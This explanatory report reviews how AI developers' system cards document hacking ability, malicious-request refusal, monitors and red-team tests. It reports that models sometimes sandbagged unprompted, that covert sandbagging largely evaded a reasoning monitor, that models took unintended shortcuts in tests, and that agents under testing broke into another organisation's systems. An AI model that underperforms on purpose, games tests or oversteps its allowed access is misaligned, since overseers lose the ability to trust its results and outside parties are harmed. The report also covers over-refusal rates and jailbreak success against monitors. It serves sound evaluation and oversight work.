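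Another odd result is that the strongest model failed Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. OpenAI patched the scenario to remove an unintended weakness discovered during the GPT-5.2-Codex release. If GPT-5.2-Codex passed before the patch, that row of the table compares results from two versions of the test.

GPT-5.3-Codex found unintended shortcuts in two scenarios. OpenAI closed them and ran the model again. The model then solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other, EDR Evasion, which tests whether a model can get past a network's detection tools. If OpenAI had counted the EDR Evasion shortcut, the score would have been 13 of 15, or 87%. Reporting this was good practice because readers learn that the final score excludes the shortcut and that the model could find it.

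### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, evaluated a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. On short, well-defined tasks, the model succeeded 86% of the time at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% at evading detection. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to plan a long attack, choose between branching paths and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its scenarios.

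Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model making partial progress, such as identifying a plausible way in, but then failing to keep its reasoning coherent across stages or to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. Irregular judged the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

That assessment is more restrained than OpenAI's. The comparison scores in OpenAI's card partly support it, because GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3-Codex at network attacks (100%) and vulnerability research (80%), and equally well at evasion. But Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the older models in its own software, which may explain part of the difference. The results also don't contradict the High treatment, since Irregular describes High as a cautious stance that early-warning scores can trigger, and offers its own results as context.

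The strongest sign of real-world ability came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open and proprietary software, and saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI does not say how many bugs they found or how serious they were, so the result is hard to compare with Irregular's result of zero.

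All of these tests depend on the model performing as well as it can. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on questions about subjects such as biology, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

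Sandbagging matters most when a developer uses low scores to rule out a level, and much less when the developer has already assigned the highest one. If a developer rates a model "below High", the card should therefore explain how the testers got the model's best performance and whether anyone looked for signs of deliberate failure.

### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI first took the same precautionary step with GPT-6 Astra, announcing on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the threshold. This claim is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex and needs stronger evidence.

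The February tests could no longer provide that evidence. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because recent models score near the top of both. It replaced them with harder benchmarks and with expert-led trials on real software.

A high benchmark score can partly reflect memory. In ExploitBench, a model must write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI warned that in one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days. A reviewer should give more weight to the second test, although its scores appear only in a chart.

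Two other benchmarks reduce the same problem. In SRE-Bench, the model must work out what privately written programs do without seeing their source code. Given four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and Sol 68.7%. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

The expert-led trials come closest to the Critical definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used software and some standard research tools. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours.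 It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

These results are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in hardened software without help, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI refers to "several" such trials and gives results for only two targets. OpenAI is right to withhold the products' names while their makers fix the flaws, but it could still publish how many targets Astra attempted and how many it failed to exploit.

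Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* helps to fill that gap. It reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra also succeeded in 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none. But Astra scored 52% at evading detection, about the same as Sol and GPT-5.3-Codex.

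Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate, so the overall result is more informative than the breakdown by difficulty. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, while Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reports two on targets that it calls hardened. The targets differed, and OpenAI gave Astra web access and many helper agents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. OpenAI's successes should count for more in judging whether Astra can break hardened software at all, because the failed attacks in Irregular's tests may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. Those failures still help in judging how many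 hardened systems Astra can break.

### The UK institute's test in December 2026

The other way for a model to reach Critical is to attack a hardened target from start to finish when given only a broad goal. The best public evidence on this came three months after the rating from a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network was Claude Mythos Preview, which did so only in April.

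The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models were told to gain control of the research part of the network and received no other guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that OpenAI also rates Critical, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

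The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Twelve successes out of twelve also leaves the true success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty.

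The institute published a long list of caveats, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off.
- The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, responding to alerts.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
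- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, unlike most companies' networks.
- The goal was a narrow one.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Switching the safeguards off was right for a test of ability. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation, because alert staff would have time to notice a 15-hour attack, and Irregular's results suggest that evading detection is one of the models' weaker skills.

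The setup error means the test did not fully measure whether the models could get in from outside. It probably matters less to the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same advantage and still failed every time. Other choices may have made the models look weaker than they are. The institute notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

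The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That conclusion is reasonable because the models had little guidance and devised new techniques during the attack. It would be stronger if the test were repeated with the setup error fixed and defenders responding. A reviewer of the original Astra card should also note that OpenAI made its decision in September, before it had this evidence.

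### Anthropic's cyber results

In the summary of the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assigns the model a named level for chemical and biological weapons, but for hacking it compares the model with its predecessors. Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests, and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. These include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a test based on the Firefox 147 browser, and one named after OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that searches open-source software for bugs.

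This kind of comparison shows that the newest model is the strongest, but not how dangerous it is. Anthropic cites Fable 5.1's greater ability as the reason for a wider safety margin in its safeguards, which means blocking some harmless requests too. But without a named level, a reader can't check whether this is the margin the company promised in advance. The individual scores are in Section 3.3 of the card, and a reviewer can look there for what the model achieved in absolute terms, such as the number of working exploits.

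OpenAI also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but its scores may not be comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI ran ExploitBench with an updated scoring method and its own new infrastructure, which raised scores slightly. It ran a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and counts an exploit only if it uses the intended flaw.

The offline rule exists partly because the tests can do damage. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into another organisation's systems. Astra was not involved. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. A capability section should now explain how the developer contained the model during testing, and whether any scores came from attacks outside the test.

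Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one model under two sets of safeguards. The model has its own system card, and the cyber results are in the third chapter, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anyone assessing the current product should use that chapter.

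## Check what is reported about refusing malicious coding requests

How often a model will agree to help a criminal depends largely on its safety training, which developers test by measuring how often it refuses harmful coding requests. Hacking scores don't measure this. Models far below any capability threshold for hacking need refusal tests too, because writing spyware for a husband to hide on his wife's phone takes little skill.

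### How OpenAI trains coding models to refuse

OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful tasks, such as explaining how to make illegal drugs, and intended that training to cover related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell them. For codex-1, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy on malware and created matching training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains how the company reused this approach for a later model.

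The training data are synthetic (generated by software) and consist of prompts, pieces of code and computer set-ups that involve malware. The code and set-ups help because a request's harmful purpose may appear only in the user's files. For example, a request to finish an upload function looks innocent until the agent opens the rest of the project and finds code that records someone's keystrokes. OpenAI used these data to teach the model to refuse some high-risk requests, answer others with only background or defensive information, and handle dual-use requests without excessive refusals or hedging.

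OpenAI's policy experts put together a "golden set" of test cases. Codex-1 refused 98% of the malware requests in it, and GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused 100%. OpenAI does not report the number of requests or how often the models refused comparable legitimate ones, though it warns that safeguards could interfere with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as operating system kernel programming.

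Anthropic describes training more generally in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It writes that the later stages aim to align the model with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have. The card's account of training does not mention malware, but a reader can find out what the model should refuse from a separate Usage Policy that lists forbidden uses.

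### OpenAI's three classes of request

By February 2026, OpenAI used finer categories than "malware or not". The GPT-5.3-Codex card sorts security requests into classes, three of which OpenAI calls the most important, and describes how OpenAI trained the model to respond to each. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Class | What it covers | Trained response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
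| Low-risk dual-use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly support an attack | Help in full | Explain why a login page is weak |
| High-risk dual-use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an agent, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems, but no theft or damage | Help as far as possible without the high-risk part, which OpenAI calls a "safe completion" | Scan thousands of servers for a known flaw |
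| Harmful actions | Working malware, theft of passwords or data, destruction, or chained exploits, on other people's systems | Refuse or steer the conversation away | Write a program that steals saved passwords |

OpenAI's monitors use the same scheme, so any ambiguity in it affects both layers of protection.

The card gives two conflicting descriptions of how the model handles the middle class of requests. In the list of safeguards, OpenAI says it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and mentions refusals and safe completions only for unauthorised destructive actions. In the passage on training, it says high-risk dual-use requests also get only a safe completion. A security tester can't tell from the card whether GPT-5.3-Codex will complete a high-risk dual-use request fully or only in part. A reviewer should ask which description is right, because that determines whether a partial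 response counts as correct behaviour or over-refusal.

The boundary of the third class depends largely on whether the user has permission to attack the system, and the prompt often contains no proof of that. OpenAI concedes that experts can disagree about borderline cases even after training. It also describes as under-studied the risk that an attacker could split a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. A test that grades requests one at a time would mark full help with every step as correct.

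OpenAI's test for this scheme measures the "policy compliance rate", the share of responses that follow the policy. The company combined real user data with synthetic prompts, kept them separate from the training data, and chose difficult or ambiguous cases. The test covers conversations and agent sessions. Some scenarios draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

This design improves on the golden set because it also tests legitimate requests. But an overall compliance rate combines two errors, helping with harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly less compliant than GPT-5.2 Thinking but more helpful with legitimate security work. If both findings come from the same prompts, the newer model probably made more mistakes on the risky ones. A reviewer should look for separate rates for risky and legitimate requests.

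The policies also differ between companies. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers use that kind of search more often. OpenAI puts vulnerability research by an agent in its high-risk class. An agent that searched a firm's source code and reported every flaw in full would follow Anthropic's policy but might break OpenAI's. Even if the two companies published identical refusal rates, their models could behave very differently.

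### A worked example: what a perfect score shows

A model that refuses all 50 malicious requests in a test may still help with some in real use. If it failed on 5.8% of such requests, it would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing all 50 (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical convention, 5.8% is therefore the highest failure rate that is plausible given the result.

With 1,000 requests and no failures, the limit drops to 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of requests gives approximately this limit. If criminals sent the model 100,000 requests like those in the test, it could comply with up to 5,800 of them under the first result and about 300 under the second. A card would report both results as "100%" or "1".

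The golden set could be close to either case. Codex-1's score of 0.98 implies that the set has at least 40 items, assuming that OpenAI ran each item once and rounded to two decimal places, because a single failure in a smaller set would give a lower score. If the set has 50 items, codex-1 failed on one, and the improvement to a perfect score could easily be luck. If it has 1,000, codex-1 failed on about 20, and the improvement is real, although a score of 1 could then be rounded up from a result with as many as four failures. OpenAI could settle the matter by reporting the size of the set.

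A large test can also mislead. The calculation assumes that the items resemble a random sample of what malicious users will ask, but OpenAI's experts chose the golden set by hand. The items also need to differ from one another. If a developer generated 1,000 requests by rewording 20, the test might reveal little more than the original 20 would.

### Refusal and over-refusal in Claude Code

Anthropic publishes more about its test of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company ran 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts ten times each, as it did with Haiku 5.5. The malicious prompts include requests for malware, code to flood a website with traffic, and software to monitor someone without their consent. The permitted ones include requests to test a website for vulnerabilities and to analyse the results of an authorised attack. The models had Claude Code's usual tools and standing instructions,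 but not the extra safeguards that deployed models may have.

The figures below come from the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card. The counts follow from the percentages, with 610 attempts of each kind.

| Model | Malicious attempts refused | Malicious attempts not refused | Permitted attempts assisted | Permitted attempts not assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 59 | 98.4% | 10 |
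| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 57 | 99.0% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 100 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 57 | 96.9% | 19 |

A refusal rate for malicious requests means little without the rate of over-refusal. Anthropic reports in Sonnet 5's system card that the model refuses malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more. This suggests that the improvement may come partly from greater caution about anything that looks like hacking, and not only from better recognition of malicious requests. Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and failed to assist with about a third as many permitted ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't require as much over-refusal as Sonnet 5 showed.

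Legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones in most products, so even a low over-refusal rate can mean many wrong refusals. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 5 would help with about 9 of the malicious requests and refuse about 307 legitimate ones, while Opus 5 would help with about 16 and refuse about 30. Refusing 277 more legitimate requests to stop seven more malicious ones would be worth it if one of the seven was for ransomware aimed at a hospital, but probably not if all seven were for crude tools that anyone can download.

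By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, assisted with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious ones at the lowest, according to Anthropic's summary in the system card. Its hacking ability also matched or exceeded that of Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. When a model is better at hacking and less likely to refuse malicious requests, preventing misuse depends more on the filters and monitors around it, so a reviewer of Opus 5.5 should give those extra attention.

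### What the averages leave out

The 59 attempts that Mythos 5.1 did not refuse may all have come from six prompts that it complied with almost every time. That would point to a gap in its training, which Anthropic might close with more examples of those requests. Or the attempts may have been spread across almost every prompt, one each, in which case someone willing to ask ten times could get help with nearly anything on the list. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by publishing how many prompts the model refused all ten times.

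The same uncertainty affects the margins of error, which Anthropic reports for its election test but not for this one. The margin for Mythos 5.1's refusal rate would be about 2 percentage points either way if all 610 attempts were independent, and about 7 points if the ten runs of each prompt always had the same outcome. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 differ by two attempts in 610, which is negligible. Opus 5's lower refusal rate is more likely to reflect a real difference, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

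A model's refusal rate in one tool is also a poor predictor of its rate in another. Anthropic gave the same models 112 malicious tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse, to carry out by operating a computer. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in Claude Code but the highest on these tasks, at 93.75%. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. Anthropic reports no success rate for permitted tasks alongside these results, so Opus 5's rate may be higher because it refuses more tasks of all kinds, including permitted ones.

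A Fable 5.1 user will probably see more refusals than the table suggests. Mythos 5.1's 98.4% success rate does not account for Fable's filters, which Anthropic says are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A card should ideally report over-refusal both for the model alone and for the finished product, because a developer can fix the first by retraining and the second by adjusting the filters.

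Anthropic has also updated this test, so Sonnet 5's 90.7% can be compared only with other results in the table. Anyone assessing Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 needs the pair of rates from those models' own card.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. The golden set reached that point with GPT-5-Codex, so it could not show whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was better at refusing malware requests, though it would have revealed a large decline. Such a test is still worth running to catch declines, but its results are weak evidence of progress. The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports the compliance test instead of a golden-set score.

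OpenAI had the same problem with its chat tests and replaced them with harder ones, built around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. The new tests do distinguish between models, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scoring 0.920 and GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.860 on requests for help with illicit activity. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use, because it deliberately chose difficult conversations. The score also counts only whether a response broke the rules, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

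Tests of difficult legitimate requests complement tests of malicious ones. One Anthropic card lists experimental, harder tests of both harmful and benign requests alongside the standard ones. For a coding model, a hard benign request might come from a hospital technician who needs to analyse a live virus found on a ward computer. It would share many words with a criminal's request, so it tests whether the model can tell the two apart.

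### Who wrote and graded the items

The same company usually writes the policy, the training data and the test. OpenAI's internal policy experts developed the golden set, so a perfect score shows only that the model follows OpenAI's policy on the cases they chose. The policy could still allow or refuse the wrong requests, and the experts could have missed things criminals would ask. The perfect scores also suggest that the set contains few of the borderline cases on which OpenAI says experts disagree.

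Another concern is whether the developer kept the test separate from training. OpenAI says it did so for the GPT-5.3-Codex compliance test, but doesn't say so for the golden set in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card. OpenAI may well have kept that set separate too, but a brief statement in the card would remove the doubt.

Refusals can be hard to grade because a response can refuse and help at the same time. In one example from Anthropic's election tests, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but described how someone could construct such a list. One grader might count that as a refusal and another as a failure. Coding agents create more such cases, since an agent may write half of a malicious program to disk before it refuses to continue.

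A developer should state in the card who or what graded the responses and how the grader scored partial help. Anthropic names a Claude model as the grader for its test of political even-handedness but doesn't name one for the Claude Code test, and OpenAI doesn't name one for the golden set. If a model does the grading, the developer should also have people grade a sample of the same responses and report how often they agree with the model. Otherwise a reader can't know whether a change of two or three percentage points came from the model being tested or from the grader.

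### The case for private test items

Developers have good reasons not to publish the requests. Once a test is online, later models may be trained on it and learn to refuse those exact requests without learning to refuse similar ones. OpenAI makes this argument about one of its biology tests, which it calls uncontaminated because it created the test in-house with a partner and never published it. Publishing the requests could also help attackers. OpenAI left details out of its public account of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards to avoid helping them, and a list of malicious requests that the model answered would be more useful to a criminal than most of those details.

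Neither reason applies to the number of items, the kinds of request, the number of attempts at each, or the method of grading. Anthropic publishes the first three for its Claude Code test, along with a few short descriptions of the requests, and it is hard to see how a criminal could use any of that. OpenAI could do the same for the golden set without revealing any prompts.

Keeping a test secret also protects it only from outsiders. The developer's staff can see which items a model fails and write training data about those subjects without copying the items. After several rounds, the score may rise faster than the model's general ability to recognise malicious requests. An outside tester with its own unpublished prompts would be a better check, because the developer could neither choose the prompts nor train on them.

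## Check the monitoring, access limits and red-team tests

Some malicious requests will get past a model's safety training, so developers add safeguards around the model to catch them. GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful example because OpenAI published its monitor's error rates and the number of jailbreaks testers found.

### The layers around GPT-5.3-Codex

Suppose a user asks the model to break into a company's payroll server, and the model starts to help. A two-stage monitor checks the exchange. First, a fast classifier checks whether it concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Safety Reasoner, classifies it as a harmful action, high-risk dual use or neither. Using the slower model only on security topics presumably saves time and computing power, but any cybersecurity exchange the classifier misses never reaches the Safety Reasoner.

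According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, the company reroutes traffic flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI also keeps a record of strikes against the user's account, reviews flagged sessions with software and sometimes with staff, and can warn the user, restrict access, or suspend or ban the account. A company whose product sends requests to OpenAI can attach an identifier for each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

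Accounts matter because OpenAI's threat model is about campaigns, such as espionage or large-scale fraud. These take sustained work, so an attacker who gets one request past the monitor usually has to get many more past it.

The last layer, Trusted Access for Cyber, is for defenders whose normal work looks suspicious, such as people who test a client's network by attacking it. Logged-in users start with the model's full security abilities, but anyone who often uses them for high-risk work must verify their identity to keep that access. Members are still monitored and can lose access if they keep asking for harmful actions.

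The card leaves unclear how much the monitor blocks in the released product. OpenAI writes that the monitor blocks both high-risk dual-use and harmful content, and red-teamers tested it in that configuration. But OpenAI also writes that logged-in users get high-risk abilities by default. If the product only reroutes or records some requests that the tested version blocked, an ordinary user could get more help than the testers did. A safety section should state how the product responds to each kind of flag at launch.

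### A worked example: the monitor's error rates

OpenAI tested the Safety Reasoner separately on users' prompts and on the model's responses. The counts below show what the published percentages would mean for 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmful responses.

| Items tested | Recall | Precision | Harmful items caught | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 778 | 222 | About 1,320 |
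| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 888 | 112 | About 2,800 |

The last column is calculated from the precision. If the 888 correct flags on responses are 24.1% of all such flags, there are about 3,685 in total, and about 2,800 of them (roughly three in four) are wrong. The monitor also misses about one harmful response in nine. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

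Whether 24.1% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second automated check, but it would be far too low for automatic bans. If every flag went to a human analyst, the analyst would spend three-quarters of their time on harmless sessions, and a real attacker would wait in the same queue.

OpenAI's table also gives a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages, without defining the term. It probably means the monitor was running almost all the time, and it can't be the monitor's accuracy.

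### Why a hard test doesn't describe ordinary traffic

OpenAI built the Safety Reasoner's test from difficult examples. Some were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and others fell near the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Security experts labelled each one by hand. The test is a good way to compare versions of the monitor, but its percentages don't show how well the monitor performs in daily use.

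Precision depends on how many harmless items the monitor checks and how closely they resemble harmful ones. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.8 harmless responses for every harmful one, so the test must have contained at least that many. Real traffic probably contains a far larger share of harmless sessions, but most of them would not resemble attacks.

A monitor that catches 18 harmful sessions has a precision of 18% if it also flags 82 harmless ones, but 64% if it flags only 10 harmless ones. The product's precision could therefore be higher or lower than the published 24.1%.

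Recall could also be higher or lower than 88.8%. Plainly worded malicious requests are probably easier to catch than old jailbreaks, which would raise it. But recall on new jailbreaks could be lower if OpenAI improved the monitor using the same failures that it later used as test cases.

OpenAI has shown how to get a more representative figure, though for a model rather than a monitor. For the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, it took conversations typical of recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model write the last reply, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. A developer could run its monitor on a similar sample and have experts label the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest. The labels on the flagged sessions would give the monitor's precision. Estimating recall would require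 a large sample of unflagged sessions, because missed attacks are rare.

### Why the two stages give no overall rate

The first-stage classifier has a recall of at least 90%. This figure and the Safety Reasoner's 88.8% measure different things, so multiplying them to conclude that the whole monitor catches about 80% of harmful responses is wrong.

The 90% is the share of all cybersecurity content that the classifier recognises in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. Most of that content is harmless, such as a question about firewall settings. A request to break into a server may be easier to recognise as a security topic, or harder if the attacker has disguised it. The labels for this test were also synthetic, while experts labelled the examples for the Safety Reasoner.

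Even if OpenAI had measured both rates on the same harmful items, the combined rate would depend on how many items both stages missed. The monitor would catch about 79% if the two stages missed entirely different items, and 88.8% if the Safety Reasoner also missed everything that the classifier missed. Only a test of both stages running together can measure the combined rate.

The rate for a whole campaign could also be different. If misses were random, an attacker who needed ten harmful responses would almost certainly trigger at least one flag. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it all ten times. Since OpenAI bases its threat model on campaigns, the most useful figures would be the share of complete simulated campaigns that the monitor and account reviews stop, and how early they stop them.

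### Anthropic's classifiers and fallback

Anthropic also runs classifiers alongside its models but blocks more requests outright. It sorts security requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5's classifiers, introduced in June 2026, aim to block everything in the first two categories. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and attacking a client's network with permission. Anthropic acknowledges that these are everyday work for security professionals but blocks them until it can better confirm who is asking.

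Under OpenAI's February arrangement, a security tester could start work at once but might later have to prove their identity. A Fable 5 user who wanted the same help was blocked from the start. OpenAI's approach therefore depends more on noticing bad accounts in time, while Anthropic's depends more on the accuracy of its classifiers.

Anthropic's safety margin also blocks a large share of low-risk requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the margin limits what jailbreaks can achieve, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that are probably harmless.

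When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers safeguards on hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It counts both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not an error rate. If 500 of 10,000 sessions triggered a safeguard and 20 sessions were malicious, at least 480 of the sessions that triggered one would have come from people with no bad intent.

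Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes these mistakes less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. It works best when users know about it, as they do in Anthropic's apps. OpenAI said that its in-product notices about rerouting appeared at first only in an early test version of its command-line tool, and that other versions would get them within days. Until then, users of those other versions could have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for a poor answer from GPT-5.2.

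For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers caught every harmful example in its coverage test. As with a perfect refusal score, that may be partly because the test was easy. Anthropic also found that the classifiers interrupted purely defensive coding much less often with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, but more often than with Opus 5. Reporting both missed harmful examples and false alarms is more informative than reporting recall alone. These results still aren't enough to calculate precision, which also depends on how many of the requests Fable receives are malicious.

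Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, even for business customers, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it will not train models on this data and will log all human access to it. A firm with confidential code has to weigh the protection this monitoring offers against letting another company hold its code for a month.

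### What OpenAI added for GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had added a check that runs while the model is still writing. OpenAI trains activation classifiers to recognise patterns in the model's internal calculations that tend to precede harmful content. If one appears, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, so good results with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it first used them, are only indirect evidence about Astra. The classifiers cover higher-risk uses, alongside the two-stage monitor that scans all conversations.

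An account's record now also affects how the model behaves. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use requests it would normally answer. A mistaken rating therefore harms an innocent user less than a ban would, but a security analyst could still lose a day's work.

The Astra card reports how well the two monitor stages work together, which the GPT-5.3-Codex card does not, so readers don't have to combine results from two test sets. The new test still consists of chosen cases, including borderline examples from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators picked out, and synthetic examples. Its results therefore don't measure how often the monitor is right in ordinary use either.

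OpenAI also added a monitor for the model's own misbehaviour. It checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, and it can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its use and powers also depend on how a customer connects to the model. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation, and OpenAI doesn't apply it to an older interface called Chat Completions. A company building its own coding tool on Astra has to check which case applies.

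The most revealing part of the Astra card covers trusted access. OpenAI gave the model several kinds of security work, once with the normal safeguards and again with Daybreak Blue, the access level for verified defenders.

| Task | Completed with normal safeguards | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system as part of a security exercise | 7.4% | 76.9% |

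The low figures suggest that the normal safeguards stop almost all exploit writing, at least when nobody is trying to evade them. The high figures show why vetting matters, since a criminal who passed the identity check or took over a member's account would have a model that completes 92% of these exploit tasks. Some limits would remain, because even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of security requests. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, but it doesn't report any test of the vetting itself, such as a measurement of how many applicants with false identities get through.

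### What red-teamers found in GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor

OpenAI ran two red-teaming campaigns against the Safety Reasoner between December 2025 and January 2026, for a total of 3,526 hours. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the safeguards separately.

| Test | What counted as success | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak campaign | One jailbreak that works on all six sample requests | 1,375 hours | 21 submissions, of which 6 worked on all six requests and 14 on at least four |
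| Policy coverage campaign | Forbidden content that the monitor failed to block | 2,151 hours | 279 reports, of which experts confirmed 132 |
| UK AI Security Institute | A jailbreak that works across a set of forbidden requests | About 10 hours | Success on 77.8% of the requests within 200 attempts |

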